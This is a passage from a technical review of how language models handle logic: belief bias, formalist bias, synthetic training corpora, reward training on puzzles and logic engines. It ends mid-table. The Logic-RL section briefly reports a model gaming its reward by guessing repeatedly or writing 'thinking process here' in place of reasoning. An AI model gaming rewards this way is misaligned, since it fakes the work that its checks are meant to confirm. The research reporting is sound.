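The clearest evidence that reasoning makes a difference comes from Qwen3-8B. It mostly accepted the nine disputed forms without thinking, but when allowed to think, it rejected nearly all of them and stopped making mistakes on the other 15, which raised its accuracy under modern logic from 70% to 98%. Zang and colleagues attribute such shifts to reinforcement learning. In support, they report that telling ordinary models to think step by step produced only part of the shift, and that models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 didn't reliably show it.

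Qwen3-30B-A3B doesn't fit that explanation, because its ordinary version already followed modern logic almost perfectly in English and its thinking version did worse. The thinking version accepted more of the disputed forms and also rejected some that are valid in both traditional and modern logic, so it did not simply return to traditional logic. The ordinary Qwen3 models with 80 and 235 billion weights were also close to perfect in English, but the 32-billion-weight model scored only about 70%. Models can therefore follow modern logic without reasoning training, and that training doesn't always make them better at it.

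The base model also seems to matter, as it did for the biases that appear after fine-tuning. The base version of Qwen3-8B could already partly distinguish the 15 forms from the rest. The Llama and Gemma base models often called valid arguments invalid, so they had less ability for later training to build on.

Gemini 3 Pro's answers depended almost entirely on whether the subject existed. This is a content effect, because the form of the argument was the same. Someone could reasonably accept a conclusion about dogs and reject the same conclusion about unicorns because dogs exist and unicorns don't, but Gemini did the opposite. Zang and colleagues suggest that it is hard to think of counterexamples about things that don't exist, so models fall back on traditional logic. Or the model may have treated the premises about unicorns as part of a story in which unicorns are real. Either way, a capable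 reasoning model can still be very sensitive to content on some forms of argument.

### When textbook logic and ordinary reasoning disagree

Existential import divides logicians, but there are other inferences on which standard logic disagrees with ordinary speakers. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested ten patterns of inference with 20 problems each. On four of the patterns, the two standards agree. Both accept modus ponens and modus tollens, for example, and both refuse to infer from "it is raining" that it is raining and cold. The other six are:

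| Pattern | Example | Follows in textbook logic? | Acceptable in everyday reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous truth | The moon is not made of cheese. So if it is made of cheese, Paris is in Peru. | Yes | No |
| Ross's paradox | You must post the letter. So you must post it or burn it. | Yes | No |
| Free choice, permission | You may have tea or coffee. So you may have tea. | No | Yes |
| Free choice, possibility | The keys might be in the car or the house. So they might be in the car. | No | Yes |
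| Implied alternative, permission | You may leave early. So you may also not leave early. | No | Yes |
| Implied alternative, possibility | The shop might be open. So it might not be open. | No | Yes |

In textbook logic, the letter example is valid because "post it or burn it" is true whenever "post it" is. The tea example is invalid because "tea or coffee is allowed" would be true even if only coffee were allowed, though few hosts who said it would mean that.

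Formalist bias is a preference for the textbook verdict when the two standards differ. Ozeki and colleagues measure it on the 120 problems of these six kinds:

formalist bias = share of answers matching textbook logic − share matching everyday reasoning

The score runs from −1 to 1, and an answer of "undetermined" counts toward neither share. It slightly favors models that tend to answer "no", because that is the correct answer in textbook logic for four of the six patterns. A model that always answered "no" would score 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33 without applying any logic, so it is important to look at the results for each pattern as well.

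The researchers tested four reasoning models and three others, all openly available. The reasoning models were nearly perfect when the textbook and everyday answers agreed. When the two answers differed, the reasoning models often chose the textbook one, while the other models frequently came closer to everyday reasoning when prompted to write out their steps. On vacuous truth, the reasoning models gave the everyday answer almost 0% of the time. Always answering "no" can't explain this, because the textbook answer there is "yes". On free choice, they gave the everyday answer relatively often.

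One reasoning model worked through a vacuous-truth problem as a logic textbook would, rewriting "if P then Q" as "not P or Q" and using the fact that this is true whenever P is false. An ordinary model's response to a problem like the one about the letter was that the second action was harmful and wasn't in the premise.

### An error or another norm?

Whether formalist bias is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. The basic prompt asked only whether one statement follows from another. "Follows" can mean "follows in classical logic" or "a reasonable person would conclude it," so neither answer to the moon example is clearly wrong. Not all logicians accept vacuous truth, either. Relevance logic, for example, requires a connection between the two halves of an "if" sentence.

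The bias would matter more in applications where people rely on the ordinary meaning of words. Suppose a company's policy says that staff may work at home or in the office, and someone asks an assistant whether working at home is allowed. If the assistant answers "not necessarily", it has misread the policy, however good its logic. A program that verifies a proof, by contrast, must not add the assumptions that people make in ordinary reading.

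Ozeki and colleagues therefore also told the models which standard to use. When asked for strict formal logic, most models, including two of the ordinary ones, scored close to 1. When asked what people would naturally infer, all the models moved toward everyday reasoning, but none went below about −0.65. The two gpt-oss models stayed near zero, giving the textbook answer about as often as the everyday one. This is better evidence of a problem, because the models were told what the user wanted and still didn't fully do it.

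However, the evidence that people would answer differently is indirect. The everyday labels come from research in logic, philosophy and linguistics, not from people's answers to the 200 problems. A language model drafted most of the problems, and experts in logic chose which to keep. People might disagree with some of the labels, so a score of −1 may not be a realistic target.

Training on mathematics and science problems, where the textbook reading is usually correct, is a more plausible explanation for formalist bias than copying human errors. Copying is unlikely because the models depart from what people are supposed to accept. Ozeki and colleagues favor the training explanation, but they did not vary the training to test it.

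### Judgments that no program can check

Many classic biases concern questions without a right answer, such as what share of a budget a manager should spend on advertising. A program can't mark an answer of 40% as right and 60% as wrong. Training on checked answers can therefore improve such judgments only if what the model learns from mathematics or code carries over to them.

A popular theory holds that people make biased judgments when they think fast and can correct them by thinking longer. If models work similarly, more reasoning should reduce their biases. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, using 30 management scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. The test covered seven models from four families. Each reasoning model either had a counterpart that didn't reason or could run with its reasoning switched off.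 Kraishan limited the reasoning to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and asked for ten answers in each condition.

The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their bias was 0.03 larger on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any of the models.

Kraishan also looked at the direction of each bias, using the score from −1 to 1 on which positive numbers match the human direction:

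| Bias | Average score | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | −0.04 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | No |
| Framing | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | No |

Only the anchoring effect was in the human direction, and it was positive in all seven models. The average effect for loss aversion was large but uncertain because the five scenarios gave very different results.

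The reversed framing effect is puzzling because Malberg and colleagues found an average framing effect of +0.41 in older models on the same benchmark. Kraishan suggests that fine-tuning may have overcorrected newer models, but the two studies also differ in their number of scenarios and scoring method. Testing one of the older models with Kraishan's procedure would show whether the models had changed or only the method.

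Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. The average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and with only five scenarios it could be due to chance.

### How much did the models actually reason?

The study has an important limitation, which Kraishan discovered by recording how many tokens each model actually used for reasoning. These are the averages:

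| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the limit eightfold never increased the average amount of reasoning by more than about 40%. For GPT-5.1, the service that handled the requests converted all three limits to a single setting. The other service providers didn't enforce the limits on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which often exceeded the lowest one.

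The best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, because Kraishan could switch their reasoning off completely without changing the model. Haiku 4.5 reasoned for a few hundred tokens and GPT-5.1 for about a hundred, and neither became less biased. This is little evidence about what several thousand tokens would do, or whether these models would reason longer about harder questions. All seven models are also at least several generations behind the strongest ones available in late 2026.

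### Risky choices with numbers

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* gives a more favorable picture of reasoning models. It compares how 20 models and 360 people choose between risky options, such as a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The researchers wrote three pairs of options similar to those in well-known experiments, but with new numbers to make memorization less likely. They changed the order of the options, described them as gains or losses, and asked for different amounts of explanation. In some versions, they replaced the probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes.

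The models formed two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave almost the same answers whatever the order or framing. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were very sensitive to both. To measure rationality, the researchers compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation was at least 0.86 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the leading conversational ones.

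The conversational models' choices only partly resembled people's. The highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and framing affected the models considerably more than it affected people. So removing a framing effect from a model doesn't necessarily remove something it inherited from people.

Ignoring the framing is an improvement by almost any standard, since the options are the same. It is less clear that everyone should maximize the average payoff. A person can sensibly choose a certain $60 over a 70% chance of $100, giving up $10 on average to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

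The researchers identify training for mathematical reasoning as the main difference between the groups. In three families of openly available models, the versions built for reasoning or mathematics were more consistent than the ordinary ones. But in Olmo 3, the difference seems to come from the first round of fine-tuning, not the reward stage. That round could still pass on the benefits of rewards if its examples came from a model trained that way.

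Reasoning models also had a smaller advantage when the prompt listed past outcomes instead of stating probabilities. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the imaginary agent, but most of the openly available reasoning models moved well away from it. When given a list of outcomes, a model has to estimate the probabilities before it can compare the options.

### Why the results on framing differ

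Both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Framing barely affected the models' choices between gambles, but it shifted their answers to Kraishan's scenarios in the opposite direction from people's. Since the models were the same, the different results must come from the tasks or the methods.

The most likely explanation is that a model can solve the gambles by arithmetic. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives the same result in either wording, and reasoning training gives models a lot of practice at this. Most management scenarios offer nothing to calculate. Kraishan reports that Knipper and colleagues also found that two reasoning models resisted framing more than other models did but had no comparable advantage on other biases.

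Models that answer without reasoning can show large framing effects in the same direction as people. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used four scenarios modeled on the disease problem: an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option kept a third of what was at stake, and the risky one kept either everything or nothing. The share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower when the prompt described losses rather than gains. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, and largest for Llama 4 Maverick.

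Extra information helped some of these models. When GPT-4.1 could read four short cards about the options before choosing, its gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards described drawbacks of the risky option, so they may simply have given GPT-4.1 a reason to choose the safe one in both versions.

Nobody has yet reported how reasoning models do on these scenarios, which would make a good test. In the outbreak and the storm, the risky option has a one-in-three chance of success, so both options save 200 of the 600 people or machines on average. Because the averages are equal, a model has to choose on some other basis. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* suggests that wording can still affect the choice, since rewording these scenarios often changed GPT-5's recommendations.

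## Can valid inference be taught with purpose-made training examples?

Training on generated logic problems can make a model much better at logic, and it has removed belief bias from some models' answers to syllogisms. But a model can score well by learning patterns that work only on problems from one generator. Gains on other tasks, such as mathematics, tend to be smaller.

People's content effects vary with how much mathematics they have studied, among other things, so Lampinen and colleagues asked whether language models might also benefit from "targeted formal education". In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) attribute models' poor logic partly to a shortage of good reasoning in human text, and mention the fallacies in online debates. They use a program to write the training examples, since it can produce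 any number of proofs without fallacies.

### How a program generates a logic problem

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, describe a generator called FLD, for Formal Logic Deduction. It works roughly like this:

1. It picks rules of inference, such as modus ponens, or the rule that lets you combine A and B into "A and B".
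2. It chains them at random into a proof, so that the conclusion of one step is a premise of the next.
3. It replaces the letters with random statements and the logical symbols with English phrases. For example, A → B can become "If A, then B" or "A leads to B".
4. It adds distractors, which are facts that look relevant but don't help.
5. It states a hypothesis to prove or disprove. In some problems it also deletes a fact that the proof needs, so that the right answer is "unknown".

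Here is a complete problem of this kind:

> Facts:
> 1. The ladder sings.
> 2. The hamburger is polite.
> 3. If the ladder sings and the hamburger is polite, then the lake is wooden.
> 4. The lake being wooden leads to the trumpet melting.
> 5. If the ladder sings and the moss votes, then the trumpet does not melt.
>
> Hypothesis: The trumpet melts.
>
> Proof: From 1 and 2, the ladder sings and the hamburger is polite. From this and 3, the lake is wooden. From this and 4, the trumpet melts.
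>
> Answer: Proved.

Fact 5 is the distractor. It would matter only if the moss voted, and no fact establishes that it does. Without fact 2, the answer would be "unknown", because nothing else shows that the hamburger is polite.

### Why the content is random

In ordinary text, believability probably helps to predict validity. Random content breaks this link. Few people have an opinion about melting trumpets, and if a random statement happens to be believable, that has no effect on the answer. In symbols,

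P(valid | believable) = P(valid)

A network trained on such problems therefore can't improve its predictions by paying attention to believability.

The examples also have to vary in content. Morishita and colleagues point out that if a model's only training examples of modus ponens are about the Earth, it could learn a rule that works only for the Earth.

Distractors and unprovable problems show a model when not to draw a conclusion. In preliminary experiments by Morishita and colleagues, models often concluded H when given only F and the rule "if F and G, then H". Such problems also include cases where the shortcuts described by the erotetic theory fail.

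However, training a model on subjects it has no beliefs about doesn't necessarily teach it to set its beliefs aside. It could reason well about those subjects and still make mistakes about familiar ones, so researchers have to test it on both.

### A near-perfect score and a paradox

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained a network on generated problems known as RuleTaker. Each problem gave up to 16 facts and 9 rules, such as "Big people are rough", and asked whether a statement was true. Any statement that didn't follow counted as false. The network was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that answered in a single pass without writing out any steps. It answered 99% of new problems from the same generator correctly.

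To test whether the model used the proof, Clark and colleagues removed one sentence at a time. When the sentence was necessary for the proof, the model correctly changed its answer from true to false 81% of the time. When the sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its answer over 99% of the time. This suggests that the model mostly, but not always, relied on the right sentences.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found a more serious problem. They defined a simple class of logic puzzles and wrote two generators for it. One chose facts and rules at random and then worked out what followed. The other first decided which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Both could produce any puzzle in the class. The researchers trained BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, on puzzles from each generator. These are its accuracies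 by the number of reasoning steps a puzzle needed:

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

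The laws of logic are the same for both generators, so a model that had learned them should do about equally well on puzzles from either. Training didn't produce a network that reasoned correctly, but limited capacity can't explain the failure, because Zhang and colleagues also set the weights of a BERT network by hand so that it solved every puzzle.

The model learned to use statistical clues instead. For example, adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to be provable in puzzles with many rules. In puzzles from the rules-first generator, the answer was "true" about 50% of the time with 38 rules and 93% with 80. After the researchers removed most of this pattern from the training puzzles, accuracy on six-step puzzles from the other generator rose from 57% to 68%.

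Removing every clue this way isn't practical. Zhang and colleagues estimated that balancing the answers for just one combination of three clues would require generating at least 56 times as many puzzles. Training on both generators together didn't solve the problem either, because accuracy fell back to 55% on six-step puzzles from a slightly altered version of the second generator.

Shortcuts such as counting the rules should be less of a problem in later work. FLD trains models to write the proof as well as the answer, and counting the rules doesn't help with writing a proof. Some newer puzzles also have hundreds of possible answers instead of two, so a clue that slightly improves a guess helps much less.

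### Syllogisms with invented words

Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, tested whether training on problems with invented words reduces belief bias on problems with real ones, such as "Siamese cats" and "felines". They used the same 64 pairs of premises as Eisape and colleagues, and the same nine answer choices, including "nothing follows".

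They compared three methods: asking the model to think step by step, putting five solved examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning. The solved examples had either the same logical form as the test problem or different ones. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Method | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | "Nothing follows" is correct | Contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 71% | 53% | 1% | 1.1% |
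| Examples of other forms | 68% | 63% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Examples of the same form | 77% | 73% | 1% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 95% | 99% | 97% | 0.3% |

The first three columns show accuracy. An answer counted as contradictory if it included two conclusions that can't both be true, such as "all cats are felines" and "some cats are not felines".

Fine-tuning removed the disadvantage for unbelievable conclusions, even though no training problem had a believable or unbelievable conclusion. Examples in the prompt reduced this disadvantage from 18 points to 4 or 5, but they didn't help the model recognize when nothing followed, even when all five examples had the same form as the test problem and so had the same correct answer, "nothing follows".

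After fine-tuning, the smaller Pythia 1.4B got 93% of the believable problems right, but 74% of its answers were contradictory. It usually chose "nothing follows" together with a definite conclusion. The scoring accepted any answer that included a correct conclusion, so Pythia could get credit by choosing both.

Putting material in the prompt sometimes works better than fine-tuning on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, a controlled study from 2025, found that fine-tuning on nonsense syllogisms helped only modestly, while models did much better with the material in the prompt. The study suggests that fine-tuning succeeded partly through association. A model that has seen "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "all X include Z" just because the words are associated. The same association would mislead it if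 "all" were replaced with "some".

For a contest on separating logic from content, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to belief bias in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. They trained small language models on syllogisms with real nouns as well as meaningless symbols. Plausible and implausible arguments were equally common among both the valid and the invalid ones, so plausibility gave no clue to validity. They also penalized the model when its confidence depended on plausibility.

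The system answered every English problem correctly, with or without irrelevant premises. In a test covering 12 languages, it also answered every problem without irrelevant premises correctly. On the hardest test, which combined many languages with irrelevant premises, it was right 89% of the time.

The penalty was unnecessary for the simplest English problems, where a model trained on the same examples without it also scored 100%. But in the 12-language test without irrelevant premises, the penalty raised accuracy from 91% to 99%. Shaikh and colleagues also credit the meaningless symbols, but the evidence for that is weak. In three comparisons for that test, symbols raised accuracy twice and lowered it once, each time by the equivalent of one or two problems out of about 190.

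### Rewarding models for solving puzzles

Generated problems are also useful for reward training, because a program can check the answers. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but then his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

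Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. The model's responses grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens. It also began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had given it examples of either.

At first, the model also earned rewards without reasoning, by guessing repeatedly or by writing the phrase "thinking process here" where its reasoning should have been. Xie and colleagues had to tighten the reward rules several times.

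In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 35 kinds of puzzle, including sudoku, ciphers and minesweeper, each with its own checking program. They adjusted the difficulty so that models could solve some of the problems but not all. But their model with 7 billion weights solved none of the training problems for eight of the 35 kinds, so they dropped those kinds for that model.

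### Rules of logic or habits of the generator?

A model trained on purpose-made examples may improve because it has learned rules of inference or because it has learned patterns in how the examples were generated. Tests with longer proofs, new wording and new rules help to distinguish these explanations.

A model that had learned to apply a rule reliably could apply it as many times as necessary. These are the results for problems longer than those in training:

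| Model | Longest problems in training | Accuracy at that length | Longer problems | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, RuleTaker | 2 steps | 99% | 5 steps | 37% |
| RoBERTa, RuleTaker | 3 steps | 99% | 5 steps | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B, syllogisms | 2 premises | 99% | 4 premises | 85% |
| Pythia 1.4B, syllogisms | 2 premises | 83% | 4 premises | 54% |
| Logic-RL | 7 people | 80% | 8 people | 67% |

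A model that has learned the rules can still lose some accuracy on longer proofs. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete about 94% of three-step proofs and 90% of five-step proofs. Accumulated errors of this kind could explain Llama's decline, but the fall from 99% to 37% is much too steep for that. They also don't explain BERT's failure on two-step puzzles from the other generator, since those were no longer than the ones it had mastered.

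The knights and knaves results are encouraging because guessing would solve only one eight-person puzzle in 256, and the untrained model solved 1%. The syllogism results are harder to judge because a memorized list of 64 premise pairs and their answers would solve every two-premise problem. The list wouldn't solve the longer problems directly, but Bertolazzi and colleagues made those by replacing one "all" premise with a chain of "all" premises. A model that learned to skip the middle of the chain could then use the list.

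Testing a model on new wording shows whether it has tied a rule to particular phrases. Clark and colleagues had people reword the RuleTaker sentences, producing rules such as "A kind person will certainly be young". The best model trained only on the original style got 67% right overall and 27% on questions that needed three steps. A model also trained on other reworded sentences got 99% right, so the difficulty may have been in reading the sentences rather than combining them. Shaikh and colleagues saw a smaller effect of language on their hardest test. One version of their system scored 84% on the original problems and 89% after they translated the problems into English. Another version, trained to give matching answers to simple and complex phrasings, scored 88% on the originals and 89% on the translations.

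Clark and colleagues also wrote new sets of rules by hand. On the most complicated set, about electrical circuits, the model trained on the longest proofs got 77% right, while the one trained on single steps got 98%. Most of the mistakes involved a type of question the generator had rarely produced, which suggests the model had learned some patterns specific to the generator's examples.

*Logic-RL* includes a test for memorization that makes a small change to each training puzzle, such as altering one person's statement. The score is

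memorization = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

The score multiplies the share of puzzles a model solves by the share of those it fails after the change. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles, and still solves 80% of those after the change, scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions quickly raised this score but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reward training improved accuracy much more and hardly raised the score.

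Inference rules absent from training are a harder test, and mathematical logic suggests how to prepare a model for them. In 1930, Kurt Gödel proved that a small set of basic rules is enough to derive every valid inference in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, suppose F implies G and G implies H. If we assume F, modus ponens gives G and then H, so F implies H. A model that can chain basic rules can therefore make this inference without having learned it as a separate rule.

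RuleTaker used only rules about "if", while FLD uses a full basic set of rules. Morishita and colleagues found that models trained on this basic set adapted better than models trained on narrower sets to collections with other rules. This is some of the best evidence that models learn rules, although they saw a few examples from each new collection before the test.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

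Morishita and colleagues later built a larger collection, FLD×2, with about 50 rules, a vocabulary of around 100,000 words and more misleading distractors. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 of its problems and tested the model on 31 existing benchmarks, none of which came from the generators used in training. For comparison, they trained another copy on RuleTaker.

| Type of benchmark | Before training | After RuleTaker | After FLD×2 |
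|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4% | 61.4% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics | 60.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Code | 46.2% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 73.7% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Other, mostly knowledge and common sense | 67.7% | 68.4% | 68.5% |

The gains were largest in logic but extended to every category. Training on a third collection of simple rule problems raised the overall average by only 0.4 points, compared with 4.4 for FLD×2, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. The model also improved at guessing the missing premise behind a conclusion, which the training problems did not require.

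To find out which features of FLD×2 mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each version. Training on the full collection raised the model's average on the logic benchmarks from 42.8% to 52.2%. Without the distractors, it reached only 49.9%, the largest drop from removing any feature, which fits the idea that models need examples where shortcuts fail. Cutting the vocabulary to 100 words did not change the average, perhaps because random combinations of 100 words are already enough to show that content doesn't matter.

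Models trained on random facts lost some of their real-world knowledge and ended up worse overall than before, unless the training method kept the weights close to their original values.

Reward training on puzzles can also help with mathematics. Xie and colleagues report that their model's score rose by 125% on AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative increases, so a low starting score makes them look larger.

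In SynLogic, training a base model with 32 billion weights only on puzzles raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 69% to 82%. But the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model also scored 82%, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to answer questions properly, which base models do poorly.

Liu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which two copies of the model trained for the same number of steps on mathematics and code, one of them with puzzles added:

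| Benchmark | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (varied reasoning problems) | 18.5% | 28.6% |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning from newly stated rules) | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.2% | 57.5% |

The two large gains are on the benchmarks closest to the training puzzles, and some of the puzzle types came from BBEH itself. The gain on AIME is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test. Still, using part of the training for puzzles did not make the model worse at mathematics or code.

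Training in one area can also hurt performance in another. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reward training, cites experiments in which training only on mathematics improved results on logic puzzles by about 13% but made models about 3% worse at programming.

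## Should inference be handed to a logic engine?

A language model can translate an argument into formal logic and leave a logic engine, a program that applies exact rules of inference, to work out what follows. This helped the models of 2023 a lot on problems with many steps. Recent models rarely need this help on short arguments, but an engine, unlike a model, guarantees a correct answer if the translation is correct.

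### From sentences to formulas

Consider this argument:

> Some animals are human beings.
> All animals are tomatoes.
> Therefore, some humans are tomatoes.

The model's job is to produce the right-hand column of this table:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Some animals are human beings | ∃x (Animal(x) ∧ Human(x)) |
| All animals are tomatoes | ∀x (Animal(x) → Tomato(x)) |
| Some humans are tomatoes | ∃x (Human(x) ∧ Tomato(x)) |

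The engine can then derive the conclusion:

1. By the first premise, at least one thing is both an animal and a human. Call it a.
2. The second premise covers everything, so it covers a: if a is an animal, a is a tomato.
3. By modus ponens, a is a tomato.
4. So a is both a human and a tomato, which makes the conclusion true.

Prover9, a widely used theorem prover, reaches the same result by contradiction. It adds the negation of the conclusion ("no human is a tomato") to the premises. Since a is human, it follows that a is not a tomato, which contradicts step 3.

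The absurdity of the conclusion doesn't affect the engine's inference, because the engine treats "Tomato" only as a label. It would go through the same steps if the label were "Mortal" or "P17".

Now suppose the model mistranslates "all animals are tomatoes" as "some animals are tomatoes", or ∃x (Animal(x) ∧ Tomato(x)). In a world with just two animals, a human who isn't a tomato and a tomato that isn't human, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The engine therefore reports that the conclusion doesn't follow, which is correct for the formulas it received but wrong for the original argument. Belief bias would produce the same answer, so a model that weakened the second premise because it was implausible would bring the bias back, even though the engine made no mistake.

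### Three systems from 2023

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, had a model translate each problem for one of four engines, depending on the type of problem. If the engine couldn't run the formulas, the system fell back on the model's own step-by-step reasoning. These are average accuracies over five collections of logic problems:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | With engines |
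|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 61% | 70% | 74% |

The paper's headline gains of 39% and 18% are relative increases, not percentage points. The engines didn't always help. On one set of simple rule problems, GPT-4 got 99% right by reasoning step by step and 83% with an engine.

Translation was the main difficulty. On questions from the American law school admission test, only 33% of GPT-4's translations ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer. When the researchers sent the engine's error messages back to GPT-4, 40% ran, but only 59% of those gave the right answer. An error message can show that the grammar is wrong, but not that the model has confused "above" with "below", as GPT-4 did in one problem.

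In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with having the model write a program that calculates the answer. To write the program, the model has to plan the solution. With a solver, it only has to state the problem, for example as x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the solver finds that x is 2 and y is 1. On word problems that call for systems of equations, an OpenAI model got 43% right with programs, 47% by reasoning step by step and 69% with the solver. When it wrote the equations but had to solve them itself, it got 55%, so stating the problem formally helped somewhat even without the solver. On ordinary arithmetic problems, where the order of steps is usually clear from the wording, programs did as well as the solver.

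The solver also detects some bad translations. If the formulas contradict each other or allow several answers, it reports this, and the system can decline to answer. On the equation problems, the solver version answered 90% of the questions and was right on 77% of those, while the program version answered 96% and was right on 45%.

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, took a majority vote over ten translations of each problem and used Prover9 as the engine. On FOLIO, a collection of problems written by experts, the benefit disappeared as the models got better:

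| Model | Step by step | With Prover9 |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 73% |

The difference for GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. But on computer-generated problems with about 19 premises, GPT-4 got 98% right with Prover9, 26 points more than without it. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell as the proofs got longer, while accuracy with the prover hardly changed.

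The translations failed in three main ways:

- They left out facts too obvious to mention. One problem said that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. No formula said that Harry was a person, so Prover9 couldn't conclude that he gained knowledge.
- They packed several facts into one label. After GPT-4 described Heinrich Schmidt as a "NaziGermanPolitician", Prover9 couldn't conclude that he was German.
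- They broke the rules of the notation. This happened in 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of StarCoder+'s.

The first two mistakes lose information but seldom add false information, so they usually lead to a wrong "uncertain" rather than a wrong "true" or "false". When GPT-4 with Prover9 answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for step-by-step reasoning. But it correctly identified only 60% of the conclusions that were true or false, while step-by-step reasoning identified 75%.

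Without the prover, GPT-4 made some familiar errors. In one problem, the premises were that foreign students with a certain visa must apply for permission to work, and that Mike must apply for permission. GPT-4 affirmed the consequent by concluding that Mike had that visa.

### A contest on content effects

These studies measured accuracy but not belief bias. A 2026 contest, Task 11 of SemEval, measured both. SemEval is a series of shared tests for language software, and Shaikh and colleagues entered their fine-tuned models in this task. In one item, the premises amount to "not all canines are fish" and "no fish are mammals", and the conclusion is "every canine is a mammal". The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The training set had 960 such syllogisms in English, labeled for validity and plausibility, and the main English test had 191. Other parts of the contest added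 irrelevant premises, 11 more languages, or both.

The organizers divided the items into four groups: valid or invalid, and plausible or implausible. Their content effect is the average of four gaps in accuracy, two between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity and two between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. The ranking used

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

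with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 100. A perfect system scores 100. The students in the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, with an accuracy of 59.5% and a content effect of 65, would have scored about 11.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a small version of Qwen3, with 4 billion weights, to translate one sentence at a time. It wrote the formulas in LaTeX, a notation common in mathematical text, and simple rules converted them for Prover9. Since Prover9 follows modern logic and the contest followed Aristotle's, the system also added premises stating that the things mentioned existed. The researchers tried several ways of dividing the work on 500 practice problems:

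| Who does what | Accuracy | Content effect |
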